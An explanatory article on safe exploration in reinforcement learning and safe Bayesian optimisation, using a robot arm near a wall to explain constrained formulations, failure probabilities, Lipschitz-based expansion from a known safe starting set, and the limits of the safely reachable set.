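# Safe exploration in black-box policy optimisation from a known safe starting set

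## Why can ordinary reinforcement learning damage the system it trains on?

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by experiment without causing unacceptable harm. It arises when an algorithm improves its behaviour by acting on a real system, such as a robot or a chemical reactor, and some available actions could break that system or injure someone nearby. In one much-studied version, an engineer wants the best settings for a machine's controller but has no mathematical model of the machine. The engineer starts with at least one setting that already works safely, and can find out how well and how safely any other setting works only by running it. The topic joined the list of AI safety problems in 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, gave it its own section and noted that it already had a sizable literature.

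Reinforcement learning is the standard way to have a machine learn by trial and error, but its ordinary form does nothing to prevent harmful trials.

### A robot arm and a wall

*GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) uses a task in which a Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with seven joints, must move its hand along a fixed path past a wall. If the hand strays from the path, it can hit the wall and damage the arm.

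The arm's state is the set of numbers that describe its condition at a given moment, such as the position and velocity of the hand. The dynamics are the rule by which the state changes in response to commands. Engineers have approximate formulas for this rule, but the exact rule for a particular arm, with its own friction and wear, is unknown.

A policy is a rule that turns the current state into the next command. An engineer usually chooses its general form and leaves a few numbers, the policy parameters *a*, to be tuned. The set of all candidate values is *A*. In a simulated task with the same arm, Sukhija and colleagues used two parameters, which control the trade-off between accuracy and effort. A controller that corrects too weakly lets the hand drift, and one that corrects too hard can make it overshoot, so either mistake may send the hand into the wall.

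An experiment is one run of the system under one policy. The arm starts from a known position and tries to follow the path using parameters *a*, while sensors record how closely the hand kept to the path and how near it came to the wall. The measurements are noisy, so two runs with the same *a* give slightly different numbers.

Reinforcement learning adds a reward, a number that scores what happens at each step, and an algorithm that adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. For the arm, the reward could be larger the closer the hand stays to the path. The algorithm has to explore, meaning depart from the best policy it has found, to learn whether another would score higher. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* pointed out that common exploration methods such as epsilon-greedy and R-max make no attempt to avoid danger. Epsilon-greedy picks a random action some fixed fraction of the time,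 and R-max treats whatever it has not yet explored as if it were good.

Many of these methods are also model-free, meaning they improve the policy directly from data without building a model of the dynamics. This is a large part of their appeal, because deriving a good model of a complicated machine is slow and sometimes hopeless. But without a model, the algorithm cannot predict before a run where the hand will go.

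### Failures as data

Suppose that some value of *a* drives the hand into the wall. Nothing in the learner's data distinguishes that value from the harmless ones until a run has gone badly. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) make the general point in *Trial without Error* that, without prior knowledge, a model-free learner will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and registered the bad result. The learner can generalise from one collision to similar settings, so it need not hit the wall once for every bad value in *A*. But it still needs a first collision, and probably another for each different way of colliding.

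Small risks also add up quickly over many trials. If each untried policy fails with probability 2%, independently of the others, the chance that 100 trials all go well is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 87%. It passes one half by the 35th trial. Keeping the chance of any failure in 100 trials below 5% would require policies that each fail no more than about once in two thousand runs. Independence is a simplification, because neighbouring settings of a controller tend to succeed or fail together. A learner could use this pattern to predict failures and reduce the risk far below 87%, but ordinary reinforcement learning does not.

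A hundred trials is also very few by the standards of the field. Deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a neural network with thousands or millions of parameters, typically needs millions of interactions with the system, according to Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*. How many failures that can involve is clear from simulated walking robots. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, counted falls during training with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm:

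| Simulated robot | Training steps | Average falls in one training run |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, which moves in a flat plane | 8 million | 3,899 |
| Ant, four-legged | 8 million | 37,600 |
| Unitree Go1, a robot dog | 16 million | 17,458 |

Even after all these falls, the Ant did not learn a good policy. Its average final reward was 259, far below the researchers' success threshold of 2,250. Each fall can mean a repair on a physical robot, and hardly anyone would train one from scratch for this long, so these counts show how often the method fails when falls do no damage.

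### Safe at the end or safe throughout

An engineer might require only that the final policy keep a robot arm's hand from hitting the wall, or that every training run avoid hitting it as well. A learner can meet the first requirement even if it breaks the arm many times during training.

The crux of the problem, according to *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), is that poor performance during learning is tolerable but safety has to hold in every episode. A clumsy run past the wall wastes a few seconds that a later run can make up, but no later run can make up for a broken arm. Papers on "safe reinforcement learning" often report only the safety of the finished policy, so a figure like "100% safe" means little unless the reader knows when it was measured.

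### Penalties

The obvious remedy is to subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever the hand touches the wall. On a real arm, this can reduce the number of later collisions but cannot prevent the first, because a penalty enters the data only when a collision happens. *OopsieVerse* (2026) describes a simulator for household-style robot tasks that registers damage to objects, and its experiments subtract a penalty in proportion to that damage. On a plate-placing task learned from scratch, the policy trained with the penalty completed over 80% of attempts safely, while the comparison run completed almost none safely. The breakages during training were acceptable only because they were simulated.

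It is also hard to choose the size of the penalty. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained a simulated vehicle to follow a weaving path that ran up to 0.7 metres outside the permitted lane, so the vehicle was rewarded for following the path over the line and penalised for leaving the lane. With a low penalty, only 1.8% of test episodes stayed within the limits. With a high penalty, all of them did, but the typical sideways tracking error rose from 0.53 to 1.11 metres. Some error is unavoidable if the vehicle stays in the lane, but the paper's own method, which relies on known dynamics, also kept every episode safe with an error of only 0.53 metres. Most of the extra error therefore came from the penalty rather than the safety requirement. On a second task, in which a quadrotor flew a loop under a ceiling, 47.3% of episodes were safe with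 the low penalty and 99.9% with the high one. All these figures are for finished policies and exclude violations during training.

The effect of a penalty may also fade. Saunders and colleagues tested this in the video game Pong, where they counted it as a catastrophe if the paddle went near the bottom of the screen. They set the penalty higher than the best score possible in an episode, so that no score could make up for a catastrophe. A human overseer first blocked every catastrophic move, and then the agent trained with only the penalty to deter it. The rate of catastrophes dropped and then levelled off above zero. Saunders and colleagues attributed this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. Once catastrophes became rare, the training data contained few examples of them, and the network relearned to avoid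 them only by causing another. The result comes from one kind of agent in 2017, and other training schemes might forget less, but the argument about the first collision does not depend on it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, concludes that safety is more than another reward term, partly because violations can be rare and catastrophic and partly because they can be unacceptable even during training. Constrained deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the penalty in the reward with an explicit limit on failures, does not solve this problem. Daneshmand and colleagues observe that the two such algorithms they tested also penalise a violation only after it has occurred.

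### Rules and sturdier machines

Engineers can also hard-code protections against the dangers they foresee. For example, a robot helicopter can have a routine that overrides the policy and makes the helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance.

When nobody has specified a danger in advance, a learning system may adopt a sensible precaution only after an accident. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), an AI agent wrote its own control programs for real robots, including a Franka arm. After an unusual posture drove the arm's elbow into a camera, the agent kept to natural postures and stayed clear of the cameras. After a mobile robot turned on the spot and hit a cabinet with the rear of its base, the agent checked every base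 movement against the area the base would sweep.

Another option is to build a robot that can withstand random exploration. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a walking research robot designed for this, with oversized motors and joints that cannot make it collide with itself. It learned without frequent human intervention, although it gradually wore holes in its feet. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that works the joystick of a games console and ran learning experiments non-stop for weeks without a mechanical failure. Ordinary reinforcement learning on hardware seems reasonable where a robot can damage only itself, and only slightly, but a sturdier robot can still damage its surroundings or injure someone nearby.

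### What simulation leaves over

Most researchers who train robots with reinforcement learning do much of the training in simulation. This removes much of the danger, because a simulated arm can hit a wall repeatedly without damage, and engineers can discard whole families of bad policies before switching on the real arm.

The gap between the simulator and the machine remains a risk. If the simulator has the friction slightly wrong, a fast, stiff policy that clears the wall by a centimetre in simulation may overshoot by two on the real arm and hit the wall. Optimisation makes such failures more likely than chance alone would, because a search for high reward tends to settle on policies that the simulator's errors favour. *The Open Ant* reports that in early work, a behaviour that earned high reward in simulation could not be reproduced on the physical robot. Javed and colleagues found that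 even slight shifts between the conditions of learning and those of use could significantly degrade a policy.

Sukhija and colleagues argue that some experiments on the real system are still needed to get the best behaviour the machine is capable of. The gains can be large. Wendl and colleagues took a driving policy from a simulator, put it on a small remote-controlled race car and let it continue learning on the track. Their method hands control back to the original cautious policy when danger threatens. Averaged over five repetitions, the reward roughly doubled and the car stayed within its safety limit throughout.

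### Search with few experiments

If real experiments are risky and slow, it makes sense to run as few as possible. Bayesian optimisation does this by using a statistical model to choose each experiment. From the results so far, the model predicts the performance μ(*a*) of every untried *a* and gives an uncertainty σ(*a*) for each prediction. A simple rule is to run the candidate with the highest μ(*a*) + βσ(*a*), where β sets how much weight uncertainty gets. The result is added to the model, and the cycle repeats. Stenger and colleagues say that tens of experiments may be enough where deep reinforcement learning would take millions. This is largely because the policy is an established type of controller, which already handles the moment-to-moment dynamics and usually leaves fewer than ten numbers to tune. The tuned policy can be no better than that type of controller allows.

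Fewer experiments mean fewer chances to fail, but if each policy has a 2% chance of failure, even 20 independent trials have about a one-in-three chance of including at least one failure. The selection rule also has no term for safety, and it rewards uncertainty, which is greatest far from anything already tried. In a small example from Stenger and colleagues, a cart balances a pole and the search tunes a single controller setting between −10 and −2. After three random runs, the model's predictions near the lower end of the range were good but very uncertain, so the next experiment used −10, the edge of the range. This is harmless and even efficient in a teaching example, but on the arm the equivalent step could be to run the stiffest controller in the range next to a wall because nobody had run it before.

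Giving crashed runs a fixed bad score brings back the earlier difficulty, since the score arrives after the crash. It also conflicts with the model's usual assumption that performance changes smoothly with *a*, because an arbitrary penalty creates a sudden drop. Constrained Bayesian optimisation also models the safety measurements, but it requires only the final policy to be safe and permits violations during the search.

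## How is safe learning written as a constrained maximisation problem?

To keep a machine safe during the search as well as after it, an engineer has to express both good performance and safety as numbers. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, combine them in one problem:

maximise *f*(*a*) over all *a* in *A*, subject to *gᵢ*(*a*) ≥ 0 for every *i* from 1 to *q*.

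The objective *f*(*a*) is the performance of the policy with parameters *a*. Each of the *q* safety constraints requires a function *gᵢ* to be at least zero, and a policy is safe only if it meets all of them.

The problem has the standard form of constrained optimisation, but *f* and every *gᵢ* are black-box functions. They have no known formula, and the only way to measure them at *a* is to run an experiment with *a*. The constraints also apply during the search, so *gᵢ*(*aₙ*) ≥ 0 must hold for every *n*, where *aₙ* denotes the parameters used in experiment *n*. An ordinary solver can leave the permitted region and return, but here a single experiment outside it may break the machine.

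If engineers knew the constraint functions, they could remove the unsafe policies from *A* and search the rest freely. Since they don't, they have to supply at least one policy they already know is safe, and an assumption that lets the algorithm infer the safety of others.

### Where the dynamics went

The dynamics do not appear in this problem, but together with the policy they determine each experiment's trajectory, or sequence of states. If nothing in the system is random, the starting state and *a* fix the whole trajectory. The engineer chooses formulas that turn a recorded trajectory into a performance score and a safety score, so unknown friction in a robot arm's joints affects *f* and *g* only by changing the trajectory.

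This makes the method very general. Stenger and colleagues note that the engineer does not need to know the control law, as long as some of its parameters are adjustable and their effects are measurable, so the method also works on proprietary controllers. However, the optimiser discards a lot of information. A run of the arm may yield thousands of sensor readings, from which the optimiser keeps one number for performance and one for each constraint. The results also hold only for the chosen task and starting state, so an *a* that is safe from one starting position might be unsafe from another.

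### The robot arm in numbers

Suppose that the arm's path runs 10 cm from the wall and the engineer wants the hand to stay at least 5 cm away. Then a natural choice is:

*f*(*a*) = −(average distance between the hand and the path)

*g*(*a*) = (smallest distance between the hand and the wall during the run) − 5 cm

Because of the minus sign in *f*, a smaller error gives a higher score. If the hand comes no closer than 8 cm, *g*(*a*) is 3 cm and the policy is safe. If it comes as close as 4 cm, *g*(*a*) is −1 cm and the policy is unsafe, even though the hand touched nothing. A policy counts as unsafe when it violates the margin the engineer chose, whether or not it causes damage. A wide margin leaves room for error but also excludes policies that would have done no harm.

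The same subtraction moves any threshold to zero without changing which policies are safe. If a quantity must stay above a limit *h*, the constraint is the quantity minus *h*, and if it must stay below *h*, the constraint is *h* minus the quantity. For example, a reactor that must never exceed 150 °C has *g*(*a*) = 150 − (highest temperature in the run).

Berkenkamp and colleagues constrain the underlying value *g*(*a*), while Stenger and colleagues constrain the noisy result of each run. If the noise comes only from the distance sensor, the underlying value is the right one to constrain, because a bad reading damages nothing. But runs can also differ physically, for example because the hand starts in a slightly different place. Suppose the closest approach follows a bell curve with a mean of 6 cm and a standard deviation of 1 cm. Then *g*(*a*) is +1 cm, which satisfies the constraint, yet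 about one run in six comes closer than 5 cm. This distinction matters in practice, since the noise term in Berkenkamp and colleagues' flight experiments mostly represented differences in starting position. An engineer can allow for such differences with a wider margin.

### When good performance is unsafe

The formulation that started this line of work, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015), required the performance of every tested option to stay above a threshold *h*, with no separate safety constraints. In the notation used here, the only constraint is *g*(*a*) = *f*(*a*) − *h*. This makes sense when harm is just very bad performance. One application was film recommendation, where the aim is to find films a user likes without ever suggesting one the user strongly dislikes.

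On a machine, performance and safety can come apart. A controller's gain is the number by which it multiplies a measured error to get a correction. With a higher gain, the arm's hand returns to the path faster and the average error falls. But the controller also multiplies the sensor noise by the same number, and because motors respond with a delay, a strong correction can carry the hand past the path. Two invented policies show the effect:

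| Policy | Average distance from the path | Closest approach to the wall | *g*(*a*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low gain | 8 mm | 8.5 cm | +3.5 cm |
| High gain | 2 mm | 3 cm | −2 cm |

The high-gain policy tracks four times as well, apart from one brief overshoot towards the wall. No performance threshold can exclude it without also excluding the low-gain policy.

In an experiment by Berkenkamp and colleagues, a small quadrotor had to move one metre sideways. They scored performance by the position error over five seconds and at first used that score as the only safety constraint. The algorithm therefore classed very aggressive settings as safe. Those settings amplified the measurement noise, and the researchers stopped the experiment after the first serious crash. They then added a second constraint, *g₂*(*a*) = 0.5 − (highest angular velocity in the run), in radians per second, because a quadrotor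 that oscillates around its target rotates quickly back and forth. With this constraint, the search stayed within the limits and improved performance mainly by increasing the damping.

A performance threshold had been enough for a simpler controller on the same quadrotor. The score in those experiments also penalised speed, tilt, rotation and control effort, and none of the 30 experiments produced an unsafe policy. But this relies on choosing the weights well, which is the same difficulty that penalties cause in reinforcement learning. A separate constraint needs only a limit, but it has to measure the right thing. Angular velocity is a warning sign of a crash, but a quadrotor could still crash with little rotation.

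### The worst moment and the running total

The wall constraint depends on the worst moment of the trajectory, so one close approach makes the whole run unsafe. Other constraints limit a total. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the example of an electric car, whose total energy use before it reaches a charging station must be less than the available battery charge.

Both kinds of constraint fit the black-box problem, because *g* can be any number computed from a run. The difference matters when an algorithm can change policies partway through an experiment, as Sukhija and colleagues' GoSafeOpt does when it switches to a backup policy. If the hand kept its distance from the wall both before and after the switch, it kept its distance throughout. A total, however, can exceed the limit even when each part is within it. Suppose the car has 10 kWh, the policy under test uses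 6 kWh before the switch, and the backup policy needs 7 kWh for the remaining distance. Together they need 13 kWh. Sukhija and colleagues therefore allow only worst-moment constraints.

An engineer can sometimes avoid this restriction by including the remaining charge in the car's state. The requirement that the charge never reach zero then applies to the worst moment, but the backup policy has to be safe from a state with only 4 kWh left, which is harder to show.

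### What the probability refers to

With noisy measurements, an algorithm can rarely be certain that an untried policy is safe, so the guarantees come with a probability. Sui and colleagues and Berkenkamp and colleagues both prove that, under their assumptions,

P(*gᵢ*(*aₙ*) ≥ 0 for every constraint *i* and every experiment *n*) ≥ 1 − δ.

Because "for every" is inside the probability, δ is the maximum allowed chance of any failure in the whole run of experiments, however long it lasts. With δ = 0.05, if a team repeated its tuning campaign many times on the same arm, at most about one campaign in twenty would include an unsafe experiment. The randomness lies in the data, while the unknown function is fixed (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*), so the guarantee does not mean that 95% of arms are safe to tune.

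A per-experiment guarantee is much weaker, because it bounds only the chance that the next policy violates a constraint. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind. Over a long series of experiments, these chances add up. An engineer can cap the total chance of a violation by dividing it among the experiments, so that a limit of 0.1% each keeps the total for 50 experiments to at most 5%. The experiments don't have to be independent, because the chance of any violation is never greater than the sum of the separate chances, but the engineer must fix the number of experiments in advance.

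Experiments can differ from published theorems on this point. Berkenkamp and colleagues' theorem covers the whole run, but it requires a confidence multiplier β that they thought might be too cautious for practical use. In their flights they used a constant β instead, which they say roughly corresponds to limiting the failure probability per experiment.

### Limits on the average

Most research on safe reinforcement learning starts from a different problem, the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward for each step and a distribution of starting states. The constrained version adds one or more safety conditions. In its most popular form, every step also has a cost, and the task is to

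maximise the expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ ξ,

where ξ is a limit chosen by the engineer.

"Expected" means averaged over many runs of the same policy, and the average can stay within the limit while individual runs fail. Let the cost be the number of time steps the arm's hand spends within 5 cm of the wall, and let the limit ξ be 1. Suppose that in 19 runs out of 20 the hand never gets that close, and in the other run it hits the wall and stays there for 10 steps. The average cost is 10/20 = 0.5, half the limit, although 5% of the runs end in a collision.

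A much smaller limit would help. When the cost counts unsafe steps, the probability of having any unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of them. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses this inequality to relate the two kinds of limit. Setting ξ to 0.05 therefore ensures that at most 5% of runs fail, but it is stricter than necessary. The policy in the example fails in exactly 5% of runs, yet its average cost is ten times this limit because its one bad run contains ten unsafe steps.

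Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, can limit the probability of failure directly. They prove that if the first policy respects the limit, then with high probability all later policies in a fixed number of updates come close to respecting it too. This guarantee covers the whole of training but still permits failures. If the limit is 5% and each update uses 1,000 runs, about 50 runs may fail in every update. This is acceptable in simulation, where they trained the policies that they later transferred to a humanoid robot and a small drone.

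The constrained Markov decision process can express stricter demands than a limit on average cost. Wachi and colleagues describe seven versions, and in the strictest the cost must stay below its limit at every step with probability one. They attribute the popularity of the average version partly to convenience, because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward and an algorithm can add the two together with an adjustable weight. According to Mestres and colleagues, common algorithms for the average version generally do not guarantee that the limit holds during learning. An average limit suits quantities such as the energy bill of a fleet of robots, where a cheap day can offset an expensive one.

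### When some failures are acceptable

Keeping every experiment safe slows the search and can put the best policy out of reach, so it matters whether a failure would be serious. In *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021) separate safety constraints from feasibility constraints, which a solution must meet to be useful but can violate during a test without serious consequences. For example, a controller that minimises energy use needs a limit on its tracking error, because otherwise the best solution is to set every gain to zero and do nothing. Exceeding that limit in a test only wastes the run. Constrained Bayesian optimisation is the better tool here because it requires only the final policy to be safe.

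The choice between constrained and safe optimisation depends more on the consequences of a violation than on the quantity measured. Stenger and colleagues illustrate both constrained and safe Bayesian optimisation with the same quantity, the maximum overshoot. An overshoot in open space wastes a little time, but one beside a wall may destroy a robot arm.

In some experiments, a failed run also yields no performance score. For example, if a controller becomes unstable and an automatic cut-out stops the run, the optimiser receives only the fact that it failed. Stenger and colleagues call this a crash constraint. It is appropriate where the cut-out is reliable enough that failures do little harm. Pass-or-fail data are less informative than distances because they don't show near misses, such as a closest approach of 5.1 cm, which would indicate that nearby settings may be unsafe.

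A failure budget lies between the strict and the permissive problems. Kim and colleagues let the engineer set how many unsafe experiments the search may run before it has to stop. A budget of zero gives the strict problem. A laboratory with three spare grippers might allow two or three failures, and someone tuning a simulation that occasionally crashes might allow many more.

Conservative bandits suit problems where gains can offset losses, unlike the robot arm problem, where no gain can make up for a collision. A bandit problem means choosing repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards. In the conservative version, the total reward so far must never fall below a set fraction of what a default option would have earned. If a shop's usual web page earns £100 a day and the fraction is 90%, an algorithm testing new pages must have earned at least £2,700 after 30 days. Once it has built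 up a surplus, it can have a terrible day without breaking the constraint.

### Safety relative to an unseen alternative

In all of these problems the engineer can compare a result with a known limit or a known default. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, consider cases where the comparison itself is unobservable. In their example, a clinical trial tests new treatments for high blood pressure, and each patient should do no worse than on the standard treatment, give or take a tolerance ω. But a patient who receives the new treatment does not receive the standard one, so nobody ever sees the result to compare with. The constraint becomes

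(result under the new treatment) − (upper estimate of the result under the standard treatment) + ω ≥ 0.

Suppose a new drug lowers a patient's blood pressure by 12 points, and past data suggest that the standard drug would have lowered it by between 8 and 13. With a tolerance of 2, the constraint value is 12 − 13 + 2 = 1, so the new drug passes. With no tolerance, the value would be −1 and the drug would fail. The threshold is now an uncertain estimate that can differ from patient to patient, so the engineer cannot shift it to zero by subtracting a known number.

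The guarantee also differs, because Avery and colleagues limit the proportion of violations to a chosen rate α. A trial of 500 patients with α = 1% may therefore include five violations. Part of that allowance must cover errors in the estimates. If α is 5% and the upper estimate is too low 1% of the time, the algorithm must aim for a violation rate of about 4%, or about 1% if the constraint contains four such estimates. When the estimates are very uncertain or the tolerance is very small, the method may keep falling back on the standard treatment and learn little about the new ones. Avery and colleagues also caution that controlling the violation rate alone is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medicine. A slightly worse blood pressure reading counts the same towards the rate as a severe injury.

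## Why is a known safe starting set needed, and how far can it lead?

An algorithm can guarantee that every experiment is safe only if it has both a known safe policy and a limit on how quickly safety can change from one policy to another. It can then work outwards from the safe starting set *S*₀, but it may have to stop far short of the best safe policy.

### The first experiment

Suppose there are eleven candidate policies, numbered 0 to 10, and nobody knows which are safe. If the learner tries policy 6 first, that could be the only unsafe one, because the constraint function could be *g*(*a*) = |*a* − 6| − 0.5, which is negative at 6 and positive at every other policy. Any other first choice could be unsafe in the same way, with its number replacing the 6 in the function.

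Choosing at random does not solve this problem. At least one of the eleven policies is chosen with probability 1/11 or less, and that one may be the only safe policy. The first experiment would then be unsafe with probability at least 10/11.

Sui and colleagues call the task hopeless without assumptions, partly because the learner does not know where to start. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, likewise observe that no algorithm can succeed without an added assumption, most commonly a known safe starting set *S*₀. Later variants of SafeOpt, Sui and colleagues' algorithm, have kept this assumption. Zagorowska, Balta and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient sample selection for safe learning*, replaced an exhaustive part of SafeOpt with a step that takes less computation, but the engineer still has to supply points that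 meet the constraints.

The need for a known safe starting set does not come from the statistical models that these methods use. *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (2026) describes a search over strings of zeros and ones that also begins from "safe seeds". The search keeps a probability of a 1 for each position. If two of three seeds have a 1 in some position, that probability starts at two thirds.

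### The step to an untried policy

Now suppose the engineer knows that policy 2 is safe, and the learner has run it a thousand times and found that *g*(2) is almost exactly 2. No number of runs of policy 2 can show whether policy 3 is safe, because one possible constraint function has *g*(3) = 1.5, another has *g*(3) = −50, and both agree with all the data. Since the learner sees the same data in either case, it will behave the same way. If it tests policy 3, it breaks the machine if *g*(3) = −50, and if it refuses, it never leaves *S*₀.

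The way out is to assume that similar policies have similar results. This is usually reasonable for a robot arm, where raising a gain by 1% should change the hand's closest approach to a wall by very little. Lipschitz continuity makes the assumption precise. A function *g* is Lipschitz continuous with constant *L* if, for every pair of policies,

|*g*(*a*) − *g*(*a′*)| ≤ *L* · |*a* − *a′*|.

The constant *L* limits how fast *g* can change. Suppose *L* is 2 cm per unit of gain, and the hand stayed 3 cm clear of the safety limit. Changing the gain by up to 1.5 units can then reduce that clearance by at most 3 cm, so the new policy is safe too. When a policy has several parameters, |*a* − *a′*| is a distance between two lists of numbers, and the engineer has to decide how to weight each parameter.

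The engineer must know *L* or an upper bound on it. Knowing only that some *L* exists doesn't rule out a function steep enough to drop below zero between policies 2 and 3. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest getting the bound from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation. Stenger and colleagues suggest a sensitivity analysis but warn that finding a bound is not trivial. If the engineer's value is too low, the learner may certify unsafe policies.

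### The expansion rule

Measurements are noisy, so even after repeated runs the learner knows *g*(*a*) only to some precision ε. A policy *a′* is certainly safe if, for some safe *a* that the learner has measured,

*g*(*a*) − ε − *L* · |*a* − *a′*| ≥ 0.

This allows for the worst case, in which the measurement is too high by ε and *g* then falls as steeply as *L* permits from *a* to *a′*. With several safety constraints, *a′* has to pass the test for each one. In Berkenkamp and colleagues' version, the test can use different measured policies for different constraints.

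Fiedler and colleagues built an algorithm, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation), that certifies policies essentially this way. It assumes that the noise in one measurement *y* never exceeds a known bound *E*, and it certifies *a′* when *y* − *E* − *L* · |*a* − *a′*| ≥ 0. The noise is at most *E*, so *g*(*a*) is at least *y* − *E*, and *g* is Lipschitz continuous, so *g*(*a′*) is at least *g*(*a*) − *L* · |*a* − *a′*|. If *L* and *E* are correct, the guarantee holds with certainty rather than with high probability. LoSBO uses a statistical model only to choose among certified policies, so a bad model can waste experiments but can't make them unsafe.

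For example, let *L* = 1, *E* = 0.6 and *g*(2) = 2. If the first run of policy 2 reads 1.5, the learner can be sure only that *g*(2) is at least 0.9, which is too little to certify a policy one unit away. If a second run reads 2.3, the bound rises to 1.7, and the learner can certify policies 1 and 3. It can keep the higher bound because both are valid.

### How far the rule leads

Once the learner has certified a policy, it can test that policy and use the result to certify others. Sui and colleagues describe this process with an operator *R*. For any set *S* of safe policies, *R*(*S*) contains every policy in *S* and every policy that the expansion rule certifies from a member of *S*. Applying *R* repeatedly, starting from *S*₀, gives a series of growing sets. If *A* is finite, the sets stop growing after a finite number of rounds, and the last one is the safely reachable set.

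Suppose the eleven policies have these safety values, which the learner cannot see in advance:

| Policy *a* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *g*(*a*) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |

Let *L* = 1, which is correct here because neighbouring values never differ by more than 1. Performance is *f*(*a*) = *a*, so higher numbers are better. The starting set is {2}.

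With ε = 0.2, policy 2 has a usable margin of 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. Each step to a neighbouring policy uses up 1, so the learner can certify policies 1 and 3 but nothing two steps away. Policies 1 and 3 each have a usable margin of 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, enough to certify 0 and 4. Policies 0 and 4 have only 0.3, less than the 1 needed for another step, so the process ends. The safely reachable set is {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}, and its best policy is 4.

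With ε = 0.6, policy 2 still has enough margin (1.4) to certify policies 1 and 3. Those have margins of only 0.9 each, which is no longer enough to certify policies 0 and 4, even though both are still safe. The reachable set is therefore {1, 2, 3}, and the best policy in it is 3.

Better precision requires more experiments. If a single run has a noise standard deviation of 0.3, two standard errors are 0.6 after one run and 0.2 after nine, so about nine runs per policy would move the best reachable policy from 3 to 4. Further runs would not extend the reachable set, because even with perfect measurements (ε = 0) it is {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}.

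Policies 7 to 10 are also safe, and policy 10 is the best of all, but the learner never reaches them. Certifying policy 7 directly from policy 4 with ε = 0.2 would require *g*(4) to be at least 3.2, but it is 0.5.

### Why a cleverer learner could not do better

Suppose a learner knows *g* exactly on policies 0 to 4, and knows that *L* = 1. A second constraint function, also satisfying *L* = 1, could match the first on those five policies and then keep falling by 1 at each step, from −0.5 at policy 5 to −5.5 at policy 10. Since the two functions produce the same data, any learner that would eventually test policy 7 under the first function would also test it under the second, where *g*(7) is −2.5. A learner that has to be safe in both cases therefore cannot test policies 7 to 10.

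The same argument works with other numbers. With exact measurements, one can always give every policy outside the reachable set the lowest value that *L* allows. The resulting function fits all the data, is consistent with *L*, and is negative everywhere outside the set.

Sui et al. and Berkenkamp et al. therefore compare their algorithms with the best policy in the safely reachable set rather than with the best safe policy. In the example with ε = 0.2, an algorithm that settles on policy 4 does as well as any safe learner could with the same knowledge, although policy 10 performs two and a half times as well. SafeOpt provably comes close to the best reachable policy, which depends on *S*₀, *L* and ε.

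A learner with more information than *L* can sometimes go further. If the engineer knew that *g* was a straight line, exact measurements of two policies would determine it everywhere, even across a gap. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines the reachable set as the policies that a statistical model could eventually classify as safe as its uncertainty shrinks. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) keeps the step-by-step definition but replaces *L* times the distance with a bound from such a model.

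Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, use a more ambitious benchmark, the best policy with *g*(*a*) ≥ ε, whether or not a chain of certified steps leads to it. With ε = 0.2, this would be policy 10 in the example. Their algorithm first runs policies chosen at random from the starting set, and its guarantee requires these runs to reduce the uncertainty about the best policy enough to certify it. That is plausible when the model treats the safety values of distant policies as closely related, as a linear model does, but knowing *L* does not ensure it for an arbitrary *S*₀.

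### Where the starting set comes from

The easiest source of a safe starting set is a controller that already runs the machine. In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026) tuned the tilt and beam width of simulated mobile phone antennas, a task in which testing one setting on a real network can take up to a day. They say experts can identify safe starting settings from experience and current deployment practice. Their safety limit also helps, because a user's signal counts as acceptable if it is above the 5th percentile of signal strengths in the initial state, so about 95% of users have an acceptable signal before the search begins.

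For a new machine without such a record, Sukhija and colleagues suggest deriving the first policy from a simulator or a simple physical model. The model can be much cruder than one used to find the best policy. Suppose a simulator predicts how close the arm will come to the wall, accurate to within 2 cm, and the arm must stay at least 5 cm away. A slow policy with a predicted distance of 9 cm is safe even if the simulator is wrong by the full 2 cm, so it can go in *S*₀. A faster policy with a predicted distance of 6 cm might really come within 4 cm, so the simulator cannot show that it is safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that starting policies obtained from simulation or domain knowledge often perform poorly, which is acceptable because the search is meant to improve them.

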